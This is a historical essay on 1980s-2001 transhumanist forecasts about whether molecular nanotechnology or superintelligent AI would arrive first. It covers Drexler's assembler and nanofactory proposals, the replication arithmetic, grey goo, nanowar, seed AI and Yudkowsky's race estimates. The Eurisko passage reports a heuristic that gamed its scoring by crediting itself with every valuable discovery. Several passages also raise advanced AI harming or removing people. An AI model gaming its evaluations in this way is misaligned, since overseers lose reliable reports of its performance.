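# Nanotechnology or AI first: early transhumanist forecasts and what became of them

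## The two technologies and why their order seemed to matter

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building complex objects with machines that place atoms or molecules exactly. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human minds in almost every field. Neither existed in the 1980s and 1990s, but many transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind) expected to live to see both. Many of them expected nanotechnology around 2010 to 2020, perhaps before any superintelligent AI. Some thought nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity unless the AI came first, and a few of these people founded an organisation to influence the order.

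Much of the discussion started from a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986). According to the Foresight Institute's own history, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that small machines could build things atom by atom, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea into a technical proposal in 1981. His book explained it to general readers and included one chapter on artificial intelligence and another on how the two technologies might end life on Earth.

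### What an assembler was supposed to do

Chemists mostly make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide, which gives them little control over where a small molecule attaches to a large one. Drexler gives the example of a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. Stirring cannot replace one particular atom with something else. An assembler, a proposed molecular-sized machine, would hold the large molecule and press a reactive small one against it at the chosen spot to form a bond. Making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts is called mechanosynthesis. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that the machine would supply any energy the reaction needs through physical force.

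Drexler's main evidence was the living cell. Ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, already read instructions from a strand of RNA and join small molecules in the order given. He argued that engineers could combine molecular parts into machines that are just as programmable but work with tougher materials, such as diamond and ceramics. He did not claim that assemblers could make everything that could exist, though readers often thought he did.

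The machine he sketched has about a million atoms, enough for ten thousand moving parts of a hundred atoms each, and looks like a box with a stubby robot arm. A device behind the box reads a tape and turns its pattern into arm movements and changes of the tool at the tip. Conveyors bring in fuel and small groups of atoms, and the arm adds the groups to the workpiece at a rate of a million per second. That speed is plausible because the arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, and shorter things can swing faster. Some enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second.

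Little of this resembles what companies now sell as nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalled that researchers working on small particles, thin coatings, fibres and transistors attracted more interest in their work once they called it nanotechnology. A coating of very fine particles may be useful, but no machine placed its atoms one by one, and it cannot copy itself. Drexler later preferred the name "atomically precise manufacturing", which avoids the confusion.

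### The replication arithmetic

An assembler can build anything its tape describes, including another assembler. Drexler called a system that copies itself in this way a replicator. It needs several arms, a tape reader, chemical processing and a simple computer. He estimated that these parts would contain under 150 million atoms in all, but assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, placing a billion atoms takes 1,000 seconds, or a little under 17 minutes, which is about as long as bacteria take to replicate in good conditions.

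Each copy also builds copies, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 2^36 machines, which is 68,719,476,736, or about 69 billion. If only the first machine did any building, it would make just 36 copies in that time. The table extends the calculation, with masses that assume the atoms are mostly carbon.

| Doublings | Time elapsed | Number of replicators | Total mass |
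|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 h 47 min | 1,024 | about 20 picograms |
| 36 | 10 h | 69 billion | about 1.4 milligrams |
| 66 | 18 h 20 min | 7 × 10^19 | about 1.5 tonnes |
| 138 | 38 h 20 min | 3 × 10^41 | more than the Earth |

The 69 billion machines that impressed readers would together weigh about as much as a grain of sand, but eight hours later they and their copies would weigh more than a tonne.

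Even a much slower replicator would multiply quickly. *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, a later design study, describes a simple replicator that takes about 28 hours per copy, a hundred times longer than Drexler's. It would still need only 60 generations, or 69 days, to reach a population large enough to make visible objects, which is a short time in which to pass a law or sign a treaty.

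The supply of raw materials is a much stricter limit. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals, and he pointed out that the bottle would run dry long before the copies outweighed the Earth. Popular accounts sometimes left this out. When Compute! (1987), a home-computer magazine, repeated the figure of 68 billion, it described the machines as building their copies from "air or mud".

### Abundance, grey goo and nanowar

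Both the hope and the fear came from this arithmetic. A replicator that can copy itself in 1,000 seconds can, with a different tape, make something else of its own size just as fast. A tonne of replicators could therefore make a tonne of goods very quickly, from common materials and with hardly any labour. Heat would slow this down. Drexler estimated that a sheet of assemblers building a slab one metre thick in a day would give off enough heat per square metre to cook hundreds of steaks. He proposed making small blocks in parallel elsewhere and stacking them. He imagined growing a rocket engine in a vat in less than a day, at under a tenth of the usual weight. The medical hopes went further. Krieger, Forste and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, listed robots small enough to enter cells and repair DNA, an end to aging, and the revival of people frozen after death.

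Grey goo is the scenario in which self-copying nanomachines run out of control and consume the biosphere. Drexler described artificial "bacteria" that eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce living things to dust within days. Such machines would have to copy themselves quickly, survive outdoors and feed on whatever they found there. Machines used in a factory would not need the last two abilities. Drexler wrote in 2006 that sensibly designed replicators would depend on specially prepared materials, and that manufacturing did not need tiny self-copying machines at all. He had come to favour the nanofactory, a desktop-sized machine with its molecular tools fixed inside.

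Nanowar, the 1990s term for war fought with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, could happen without an accident. Drexler expected engineers to design and simulate products for years before anyone could build them, which he called "design-ahead". A state might therefore have complete weapon designs on file when the first assembler worked, and large numbers of the weapons within days. A replicator that could destroy all life would be a speck of ordinary elements, whereas nuclear bombs need rare isotopes and large plants. The move to nanofactories weakens this worry much less than it weakens the worry about grey goo. Drexler estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less, and if those products are more factories, their number can keep doubling under an owner's control.

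### Seed AI

AI had its own version of the loop. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer and writer, described a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence for the next redesign, until it exceeds human ability. He used the word "Singularity" for the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Others used it more loosely, for the point of fastest technical progress or for a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future.

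He and Drexler both pointed to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat and others developed at Stanford University, as an early sign. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could propose new ones and rate the old ones. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of a naval war game with two hundred pages of rules. The other players laughed at the fleet, but it won. Lenat won again in 1982 under changed rules. He credited about 60 percent of the result to himself and 40 percent to the program. Eurisko's heuristics also tended to exploit its scoring system. One reached the top rating by recording itself as a contributor to every valuable discovery.

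Eurisko was weak evidence for a superintelligence because it worked in narrow fields and Lenat culled its results each morning. Drexler could get his 1,000 seconds by counting atoms and dividing by speed, but nobody knew how long a program would need to make itself twice as capable, or whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder. Drexler admitted this difference. He thought assemblers required only engineering within known science, while real artificial intelligence would need new science, which put it "beyond firm projection".

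### How each technology could bring the other

Nanotechnology could help AI by supplying hardware. A nanocomputer is a computer with molecular-sized parts, and Drexler calculated that even a mechanical one, with rods for wires, could fit into a box the size of a bacterium along with a billion bytes of storage. Electronic versions would be thousands of times faster than the microcomputers of his day. The Extropian FAQ estimates the raw power of a human brain at 10^17 bits per second. It puts the computers one could buy in 1998 for the cost of hiring an engineer at 2 × 10^12, about 50,000 times less. If computing power doubled every two years, ordinary progress would close that gap in about 32 years. According to another answer in the FAQ, nanotechnology would bring computers millions of times faster and denser than existing ones, which would close the gap at once.

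Drexler argued that molecular machines could provide a route to artificial intelligence even if faster hardware didn't solve the software problem. They could map a brain cell by cell, and engineers could then build an artificial copy without understanding how it thinks. Because electronic switches and signals are much faster than nerve cells, he expected the copy to run about a million times faster than the original. He pictured a sapphire block the size of a coffee mug, cooled by fast-flowing water, that would do a year of a human engineer's work every ten seconds. All of this depended on assemblers. Without them, faster hardware had led to much less by 2006, when Drexler noted that computer power had grown 10,000-fold in twenty years but machine intelligence still needed new ideas.

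AI could also help nanotechnology by doing the design work. The first assemblers would probably need new proteins that fold into exact shapes, and in 1986 biochemists could not reliably predict how a long protein chain would fold. Drexler expected automated engineering systems to bring about the first assembler sooner by inventing molecular machines, much as Eurisko had invented electronic devices. A superintelligence might do the same work in a small fraction of the time.

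This half of the argument has a gap. Drexler conceded that experiments would slow down an AI doing engineering work, but he thought the delay would be modest because assemblers could build test equipment in minutes and run a million experiments at once. An AI that arrived before assemblers would have to build its first molecular machine in ordinary laboratories at ordinary speed, unless it could calculate nearly everything beforehand. The time between the two technologies might therefore depend on which came first.

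If the link held even roughly, the world would have little time to adapt between the two arrivals, and the first technology would shape the conditions under which the second appeared. If assemblers came first, people might build a superintelligence during an arms race, or go extinct before they could build one. If AI came first, a superintelligence might keep assemblers under control, provided that it was friendly to people. Drexler did not assume it would be, and warned that advanced AI systems could "maneuver people out of existence".

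### The people who took up the question

The groups that argued about this were small and overlapped. The Extropians were a transhumanist movement that grew up around *Extropy*, a magazine Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. They used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to stand for intelligence, vitality and growth. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. According to *The Subculture*, a history of the movement, there were a couple of hundred Extropians by the time More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. The magazine later had several thousand subscribers, according to *The Extropian Creed*. *Engines of Creation* was on the Extropians' list of ten basic books, and most of them looked forward to both technologies.

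Their email list was the main place for debate. In June 1999 someone mentioned that old messages might be lost, and Yudkowsky protested in capital letters that they were source material for future schoolbooks. More (1999), in a message headed *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, saying that he himself had practically everything since the list began "in 1991 or 1992".

The Foresight Institute was more respectable. Drexler co-founded it in 1986, as his book came out, to promote the benefits of molecular nanotechnology and prepare for its dangers. It held its first research conference in Palo Alto in October 1989 and later gave annual prizes to working scientists. When it started a nanotechnology blog in May 2000, the first post announced a paper by Yudkowsky on how to build a seed AI.

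The singularitarians worked to bring about the Singularity rather than only expecting it. Yudkowsky was their chief writer, and they had their own mailing list. In July 2000 they gained a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, founded to create a seed AI before nanotechnology could destroy humanity.

Members of all these groups had read Drexler, and many accepted that either technology, once developed, might soon lead to the other. That left them to settle which would come first and whether anyone could change the order.

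## Drexler's route to the assembler and the dates attached to it, 1981 to 1995

To predict which technology would come first, people needed dates for both, and Drexler was the obvious person to ask about nanotechnology. He had worked out in some detail how engineers could get from ordinary chemistry to an assembler. He gave dates later, and was much less confident in them than in the route.

### Proteins as machine parts

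Drexler (1981) set out the first version of the route in *Molecular engineering*, a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He thought chip makers would never control single atoms by carving small features out of larger pieces of material, because this method handles atoms in bulk. Cells instead build from smaller parts. They make proteins, which are exact to the atom, and many proteins have matching surfaces that pull them together into larger structures. More than 50 different proteins come together this way to form a ribosome, even in a test tube.

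By 1981 genetic engineers could make bacteria produce new proteins, and Drexler saw these proteins as possible machine parts. He listed the cell's equivalents of ordinary components, including collagen fibres that serve as cables, chemical bonds that can act as bearings, and the reversible rotary motor that turns a bacterium's tail. A designer who could specify new proteins might combine such parts into a machine with an arm and tools.

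The obstacle was that chemists could not predict how a protein would fold from the order of its amino acids. Drexler replied that engineers have an easier problem. Chemists must explain whatever sequences evolution has produced, and natural selection keeps proteins that fold reliably even when their folding is hard to predict. Engineers can limit themselves to sequences that fold predictably. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 1,000 has about 10^1300 possible sequences. If only one in 10^700 folded predictably, engineers would still have 10^600 to choose from. To find such sequences, Drexler relied on design rules, such as where to place electrically charged groups and groups that repel water.

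He was soon proved right about this step. In 1988 William DeGrado and a colleague at the chemical company DuPont described a small protein they had designed from scratch. Drexler noted in a follow-up that the protein took 22 kilocalories per mole to unfold, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size, while chemists still could not predict how natural proteins fold. Protein design has since become a large field, and according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* it now relies heavily on machine learning. But the next step did not follow automatically. Drexler complained to Eisenhart in *Nanotechnology* (1992) that the biologists and chemists doing this work mostly imitated nature and made little effort to produce building blocks for larger machines.

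Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler wanted to use them only to build a second generation out of stiffer, more densely bonded material. The second-generation machines could work at extreme temperatures or low pressure, with chemicals too reactive for an ordinary flask. He wrote that anyone who rejected this conclusion had to believe that protein design would stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot be made of protein, or that protein machines could not build the second generation.

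This is a good argument that assemblers are possible, but it leaves open how long each stage would take. Drexler gave no dates in the paper and warned twice that it would be foolish to play down the time and effort required.

### A microscope with a hand

*Engines of Creation* kept the two stages, with crude protein machines building tougher and more capable ones. By the early 1990s, the scanning tunnelling microscope seemed to offer another way to make the crude machines. It maps a surface by moving a very sharp tip across it, and the tip can also push atoms around. In *Nanotech*, a report for the magazine Wired, Platt (1993) described how Don Eigler of IBM had used one in 1990 to arrange xenon atoms into the letters "IBM". Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher who designed molecular machinery with Drexler, told Platt that handling molecules with such a tool was like building a wristwatch with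 a sharpened stick.

Drexler told Eisenhart that he planned to use a related instrument, the atomic force microscope, which can move its tip in three dimensions, much like a robot arm. Because the tip is a rough lump, he proposed attaching a fragment of an antibody, a protein that grips one particular kind of molecule. The microscope could then hold a reactive molecule and put it where it should form a bond.

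The first products would be scientific instruments, because a single molecular device can produce valuable information. Drexler's example was one that reads a strand of DNA as it feeds through. Each experiment would take about a day, so researchers could quickly find out what had gone wrong and try again. After a few years of this, they might build a machine with about a hundred moving parts that could position molecules itself, following instructions sent as sound waves. It could then build more machines like itself.

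From there the costs would fall quickly. Even at a thousand dollars per gram, each molecule would cost much less than a billionth of a dollar. An early use might be a memory chip holding more than 10^15 bits, a million times as many as the billion-bit chips then being discussed, and the profits would pay for more advanced machines. Platt found that Drexler had not decided between the microscope and folded molecules and wanted vigorous research on both. Having two routes made it more likely that one would work, but both still required the hundred-part machine, which nobody had built.

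### The calculations of *Nanosystems*

In 1992 Drexler published *Nanosystems*, a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at MIT. The book replaced the swarms of assemblers he had imagined in 1986 with the nanofactory. *Part I*, the Foresight Institute's introduction to the subject, compares the factory in size to a microwave oven. It would take in pure chemicals and produce goods made of diamond and sapphire.

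Heat was one of the main problems the book had to address, because it makes every molecule vibrate, and an arm that shakes too much would attach its load to the wrong atom. Vetter (1994), in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*, summarised a talk in which Drexler told supporters of the Foresight Institute that a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre was achievable and would make such mistakes extremely rare at room temperature. By the standard formula for thermal vibration, the likelihood that the arm is a distance *x* off target is proportional to exp(−*kx*²/2*k*_B*T*), where *k* is the stiffness, *T* the temperature and *k*_B Boltzmann's constant. For a displacement of 0.15 nanometres, about the distance between two bonded carbon atoms, the exponent is about −27, so the arm is roughly 600 billion times less likely to be there than exactly on target.

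Drexler proposed convergent assembly for making objects as large as a car, which seems impractical with an arm that places one molecule at a time. Small arms would join molecules into blocks, larger arms would join those into bigger blocks, and so on. If joining two pieces took one second at every stage, a hundred stages would combine 2^100 small molecules, about 10^30, in 100 seconds. Vetter called this a great oversimplification, but the smaller arms would almost certainly work faster than one operation a second.

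Heat and energy supply set a slower pace. According to Vetter, Drexler calculated that a factory weighing about one kilogram could take in 1.6 kilograms of chemicals and 0.9 kilograms of oxygen an hour. It would produce one kilogram of goods and 1.5 kilograms of pure water, with 3.6 kilowatts to spare. At that rate it could in principle copy itself in about an hour.

These calculations describe a finished factory. Drexler told Eisenhart that he had started with long-term capabilities partly because they were in many ways simpler than the first steps. His case was therefore best supported for the technology furthest from anything a laboratory could do. The first steps, which would largely determine the date, had received much less study.

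### Design-ahead and automated engineering

Drexler and Merkle were already practising design-ahead on machines that nobody could yet build. They had designed bearings of hundreds to thousands of atoms and a set of planetary gears, and checked the designs with chemists' modelling software. By 1993, according to Platt, they were working on a robot arm of about four million atoms. At the 1994 meeting, Ted Kaehler of Apple Computer pointed out that proteins posed the opposite problem from Merkle's bearings, because engineers could make proteins but were poor at designing them.

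Design-ahead was the reason to expect a sudden arrival. Engineers usually spend years learning what to do with a new material or tool, but much of that delay would disappear if they had already done the work on computers. The public might see only laboratory progress for years, then a large number of finished products almost at once. A date for the first assembler was therefore also roughly a date for the weapons. If the assembler arrived five years earlier than forecast, people might have no time to prepare.

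The argument works better for some products than for others. A simulation can miss things that a test would reveal, and Drexler told his 1994 audience that some designs were still far off. A diamond window pane looked simple, but machines to repair cells looked much harder, and he suggested that engineers might have to use artificial evolution to work out their details. Medicine could therefore lag well behind simpler uses of the same machines.

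In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler also expected AI to bring the first assembler sooner. He distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. An automated engineer would need only technical AI. It could invent molecular machines without being able to hold a conversation, so it might arrive well before anything that seemed human. It would also add to the stock of finished designs, and human engineers would no longer limit the speed of the work.

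Drexler does not seem to have allowed for this help in his dates. When Eisenhart asked him in 1992 how computers fitted in, Drexler mentioned controlling microscopes, interpreting their images and helping people to design molecules. If AI progressed faster than expected, the assembler would also come sooner, but the forecasts treated its date as fixed.

### Where "fifteen years" came from

On 26 June 1992 Drexler testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. Regis, in *It's a small, small world*, describes Gore as a big fan who summed up the idea for Drexler. As Gore understood it, the basic research breakthroughs had already happened and only the applications were missing. Gore then asked Drexler what he would expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology received the kind of support biotechnology had received over the previous ten years.

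Drexler said that timing was one of the hardest questions to answer, because he could calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery but not the progress of a research programme with a series of challenges ahead of it. He then gave his usual answer, that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications, which meant 2007. This is a weak claim, since a person can find fifteen years unsurprising and still think thirty more likely.

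He showed his working to Eisenhart later that year:

- A crude version of the microscope with a hand would take a few months.
- Turning it into a capable tool, and learning to build with it, might take five years. By then researchers could plausibly make machines with a hundred moving parts.
- Those machines would start a "multi-year" effort to make larger amounts of more complex products.
- Advanced molecular manufacturing might take another five years, with large resources going into what was already a useful technology.

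He put the total at fifteen years, which leaves about five for the middle effort as well, but said he "wouldn't place any great confidence" in the number. The total assumes that every step works and that somebody pays for it promptly, and a setback at any step would delay all the later ones. In the same interview Eisenhart noted that the United States had committed little money to the field.

Drexler was vaguer elsewhere. The Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter from his 1991 book with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes the timetable as unpredictable and leaves open whether the technology will take ten years, fifty or a hundred. According to Vetter, Drexler said in October 1994 that people who wanted to rely on nanotechnology should plan on twenty years, and people who feared that a competitor would get it first should plan on ten. The resulting planning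 dates, 2014 and 2004, reflect different kinds of caution, and neither is a best guess.

Another origin of the year 2015 is a prediction Drexler gave Wired in 1993, preserved in a database at Elon University. He wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", by which time the parts of electronic devices would shrink to the size of molecules. He was extrapolating from the chip industry, although he had told Eisenhart that its methods did not lead to the same destination as his own. The trend might indicate when chip makers would want molecular parts, but not when anyone would be able to build an assembler.

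At the 1994 meeting, Drexler also responded to people who thought nanotechnology was a century away by asking what work between 2035 and 2045 would be so difficult that decades more would remain. Someone else compared nanotechnology with AI and fusion power, whose supporters had also promised a great deal. Drexler repeated the argument from his book that nanotechnology, unlike AI, needed no new science, and said that fusion had open scientific questions too. But engineering can take a very long time even when the science is settled, and he had told Gore that he could not calculate how long it would take.

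### The doubts in print

Critics mostly asked whether assemblers could work at all, and few offered dates of their own. The *New York Times* reviewer of *Engines of Creation* doubted that the revolution would come soon, pointing out that evolution had needed about two billion years to get from the first cells to anything as complex as a nerve. Drexler could fairly answer that engineers do not work by random mutation. In another review, the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted the book's central argument and agreed with what he took to be Drexler's estimate of under fifty years.

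A more technical exchange appeared in the *Whole Earth Review* in the summer of 1990. The science journalist Simson Garfinkel had shown Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists, many of whom laughed, and his *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990) reported several of their objections. Robert Silby, a chemist at MIT, said that molecules vibrate and bend and would not behave like rigid machine parts. Garfinkel added that a single atom sticks to almost anything, so an arm that picked one up might lack the energy to let go of it. Rick Danheiser, Silby's colleague at MIT, said that parts of a proposed nanocomputer contained rings of atoms too unstable to exist.

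Drexler had good answers to some of these objections. All machines vibrate and bend, and he had calculated how much his would. He admitted that "atom by atom" was loose language. The arms would use tools that carry small reactive groups, and each operation would typically add a few atoms. The unstable rings react with one another when they meet, even at 25 degrees above absolute zero, but in a nanocomputer they would be fixed in place and could not meet. Drexler telephoned Danheiser, who agreed with him about this.

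Garfinkel's point about tools was harder to answer. Living things need a specialised protein to handle nearly every molecular fragment, and he asked how a limited set of tools could build a wide variety of products. Drexler replied that chemists, living organisms and home workshops all do so, but that does not show which tools to make. Garfinkel also complained that attacking a particular design was useless, because Drexler could always draw another. Drexler thought the method should work this way, because he wanted to show that machines with certain abilities were possible and expected later engineers to have better designs.

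George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, objected that the word "assembler" only names something nobody knows how to make. He compared the discussion to planning car production in a world without lathes, drill presses or welders. This objection applied directly to the dates, because if the first tools do not exist, nobody has the experience to estimate how long the later steps will take. Edward Wolf, who had run a national laboratory for very small devices at Cornell University, told Platt that scientists had "no idea how to do 3-D assembly" and that publicity had oversold nanotechnology. He also said he had not thought Drexler's work important enough to read, which makes his opinion of it less useful.

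Drexler's newer route depended on the atomic force microscope. Calvin Quate of Stanford University, who had helped invent it, did not think people should take Drexler seriously. That was only an opinion, but it was a bad sign for the schedule, because Drexler needed people with Quate's skills to start on the first step and some of them did not want to be involved.

### Five forecasters and two averages

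In August 1995 Wired published forecasts from five people about, among other things, when a molecular assembler and a nanocomputer would arrive. The forecasters included the chemists Robert Birge and Richard Smalley, the materials scientist Donald Brenner, and J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who moderated an Internet discussion group on nanotechnology.

| Forecaster | Assembler | Nanocomputer | Years between |
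|---|---|---|---|
| Birge | 2005 | 2040 | 35 |
| Brenner | 2025 | 2040 | 15 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 2017 | 2 |
| Hall | 2010 | 2010 | 0 |
| Smalley | 2000 | 2100 | 100 |
| Mean | 2011 | 2041 | 30 |

Of the five experts, only Birge put the nanocomputer close to thirty years after the assembler, which is the gap between the mean dates of 2011 and 2041. Drexler and Hall put the two machines within two years of each other, and the other three put them 15 to 100 years apart. Without Smalley, who gave 2100 for the nanocomputer, the nanocomputer mean falls from 2041 to 2027 and the assembler mean rises from 2011 to 2014.

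The differences make more sense if the five were thinking of different machines. Drexler's assembler can build almost any stable structure, including computer parts, and design-ahead would provide the plans, so on his view a nanocomputer should follow almost immediately. Hall's answer fits the same view, and a general-purpose assembler may need a tiny computer to control it anyway. Smalley expected an assembler in five years and a nanocomputer a century later, so he probably did not mean this kind of machine. He may have been thinking of something much more limited that a scientist could still call an assembler, such as a microscope tip that can place a few reactive molecules.

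Smalley later became the best-known opponent of Drexler's assembler, so his date of 2000 should not count as support for it. If he and Birge were both thinking of simpler devices, the forecasts for a machine that could copy itself and build almost anything came from only three people and ran from 2010 to 2025. The average of 2011 may not reflect a consensus, since two of the earliest dates in it could be for simpler devices.

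### The dates for AI

In 1993, the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge gave a range of dates for greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge (2010) restated it in *The Technological Singularity*, saying he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered several routes besides AI, including technology that makes people smarter and networks that combine people with computers. The 32-year hardware gap in the Extropian FAQ, counted from 1998, would close around 2030, at the end of Vinge's range, and someone would still have to write the software.

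Compared with Vinge's range, the mean date of 2011 for the assembler suggests that nanotechnology was slightly ahead. But the mean date for the nanocomputer was 2041, so assemblers would exist for thirty years before they provided AI with much better hardware. That would leave a long time for accidents and wars, unless AI could run on ordinary chips. Drexler's own dates were only two years apart. He predicted the assembler for 2015, the year Yudkowsky later used in his own planning, and the nanocomputer for 2017, almost exactly the middle of Vinge's range.

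## AI as a race against nanotechnology, 1996 to 2001

Yudkowsky only later came to expect nanotechnology to come first. In November 1996, while still a teenager, he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, telling them that human history would end in less than thirty years. He said superintelligence would arrive so soon that nobody would have time to get used to nanotechnology, as the characters in the novel *The Diamond Age* had done.

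Like the Extropian FAQ, Yudkowsky got the date by comparing the speed of computers with that of the brain, but he assumed that computer speed doubled every eighteen months instead of every two years. He estimated that the brain was 100,000 times faster, so computers would need almost 17 doublings, or 25 years, to catch up in late 2021. After that, computers would do the research on faster computers, and each doubling in their speed would halve the time needed for the next. The first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and all of them together no more than three years, which gives a date of about 2025. In the same message, Yudkowsky called these arguments "actually totally implausible" and offered them only as a quick introduction.

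### "No later than 2010"

In the message he also advertised "Staring into the Singularity", an essay on his website that he kept revising. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a critical essay about his forecasts, quotes long passages from a version of about 1999. When he wrote those passages, he no longer assumed that superintelligence would arrive before nanotechnology. He believed Drexler was now giving a rough date of 2013 for nanotechnology, and he himself guessed "no later than 2010".

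His evidence was mostly recent laboratory news. Machines could produce any sequence of DNA, and biologists knew how to turn DNA into proteins. Atomic force microscopes could put single atoms in place and had just formed chemical bonds. He remembered a graph that projected people would be able to work with single atoms around 2035, but dismissed it because it was older than the scanning tunnelling microscope.

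He also argued that 100 kilobytes of information from the future could describe a protein that would build a device to provide nanotechnology overnight. If so, laboratories already had the equipment and lacked only a design. But nobody knew how long finding the design would take, and people could have said something similar about many inventions decades before anyone made them. Drexler's route had the same gap, since nobody had yet used the existing tools to build the machine with a hundred moving parts.

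Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology because he thought deliberate misuse of nanotechnology was virtually certain. He borrowed Mitchell Porter's phrase for the situation, a race between superweapons and superintelligence. He argued that civilisation had only two stable states in the long run: it would either create a superintelligence or wipe itself out. Any other state would eventually lead to one of these, possibly after many cycles of war and recovery.

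Suppose that each year brings a small, constant chance *s* of superintelligence and a small, constant chance *h* of extinction. Superintelligence then comes first with probability *s*/(*s* + *h*). If *s* is 1 percent and *h* is 3 percent, the probability is 25 percent, however long that takes. People can improve it only by raising *s* or lowering *h*. Yudkowsky chose to work on superintelligence. In a March 1999 message, part of which appears in the satirical forum post *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he wrote that he did not mind whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was in a hurry only because a longer wait gave humanity more time to destroy itself.

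### Why deterrence would fail

The argument depended on nanotechnology leading to destruction rather than to cheap rocket engines and cures for aging. In January 1999, a member of the Extropian list asked others how the next few major technologies would turn out. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Major Technologies* that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive". He expected researchers at the Foresight Institute or the nanotechnology company Zyvex to publish their results naively, after which someone would turn the Earth into grey goo.

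He thought that security might help a little. Zyvex could make its researchers take the best available truth tests and work in groups of three, because two people might conspire. Ideally the equipment would be on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon, though he did not expect this to happen. He thought humanity's main hope was a "quick kill via AI", by which he meant building a superintelligence before the trouble started. He expected the matter to be over by 2025, with 2005 as the earliest date and 2040 as the latest.

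Brown (1999), a list member with his own projections, answered within hours. He pointed out that the people at Foresight took grey goo seriously and had thought hard about how to avoid it. He also disputed that a nuclear war set off by nanotechnology would wipe out humanity. He argued that even the Cold War arsenals had been too small for that, and that a war in 1999 would at worst set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades. The death toll would be huge, but he thought the Singularity would still happen.

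Yudkowsky replied that Foresight's thinking dealt with the wrong danger. The main defence under discussion was the "active shield", a system of defensive nanomachines that would find and destroy hostile ones. He accepted that shields might stop assemblers that had malfunctioned, but thought that machines designed as weapons would beat them every time. Nuclear weapons had not led to war because each side expected the other to retaliate. He listed four reasons why this would not work for nanotechnology:

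- The weapons would be far more destructive.
- A country could develop them with less visible preparation, so its rivals would have less warning.
- They would give a greater advantage to whoever struck first.
- The attacker would gain more by using them.

A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close might therefore attack while it still could. This was a much better argument than the one about naive researchers, because it did not depend on anyone being careless or insane. It did require defence to stay weaker than attack, which Yudkowsky asserted but did not show. He conceded more on nuclear war, calling Brown's account "reassuring", but wrote that survivors would face the same choice again and guessed that the resources for nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet.

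Yudkowsky wrote at greater length about the danger in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he also described seed AI. By then he thought nanowar was far more likely than grey goo and far more deadly. He expected powerful organisations to develop the weapons as fast as possible, try to keep them from everyone else, and immediately use them for blackmail or attack, while people inside and outside these organisations tried to seize control. His plan depended on nanotechnology leading quickly to war, but he had less detail about this than about the programming language he wanted to write. He admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, and he could not find any account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what people could do at each stage, or how long the software would take.

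### The estimate of March 1999

In late March 1999, Yudkowsky gave numerical estimates for the race, which a list member known as den Otter quoted in full before objecting to them. As den Otter quotes him, Yudkowsky thought humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", and then gave a realistic date and the earliest plausible date for each event.

| Event | Most realistic | Earliest |
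|---|---|---|
| Nanowar | before 2015 | 2003 |
| Superintelligence from a seed AI | 2020 | 2006 |
| Superintelligence from an enhanced human | 2040 | 2025 |

Nanowar comes first in both columns. Elisson, the seed AI Eliezer Yudkowsky was designing, could arrive first only if its development went unusually well and nanotechnology came slowly.

Some later accounts of the estimate are wrong. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as giving nanotechnology more than a 70 percent chance of arriving between 2003 and 2015, but the quotation does not match the wording of the March message. The satirical forum post also treats 70 percent as his estimate, in this case of the chance that nanotechnology would cause human extinction. His 30 percent was the chance that humanity would survive at all, so the other 70 percent includes worlds in which a superintelligence kills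 everyone. Yudkowsky did use a figure of 70 percent in a message from March 2000, but as an upper limit on the chance of success.

Den Otter thought Yudkowsky should fear superintelligence more than nanotechnology. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", but thought people would be helpless against a superintelligence, or "Power", as the list called it. He would accept a Singularity only if he became the Power himself, and he wanted to delay it until he could, almost regardless of the consequences. If war broke out, he wanted to wait it out on Mars, using a scaled-up version of a plan by the engineer Robert Zubrin, and continue research there on uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer.

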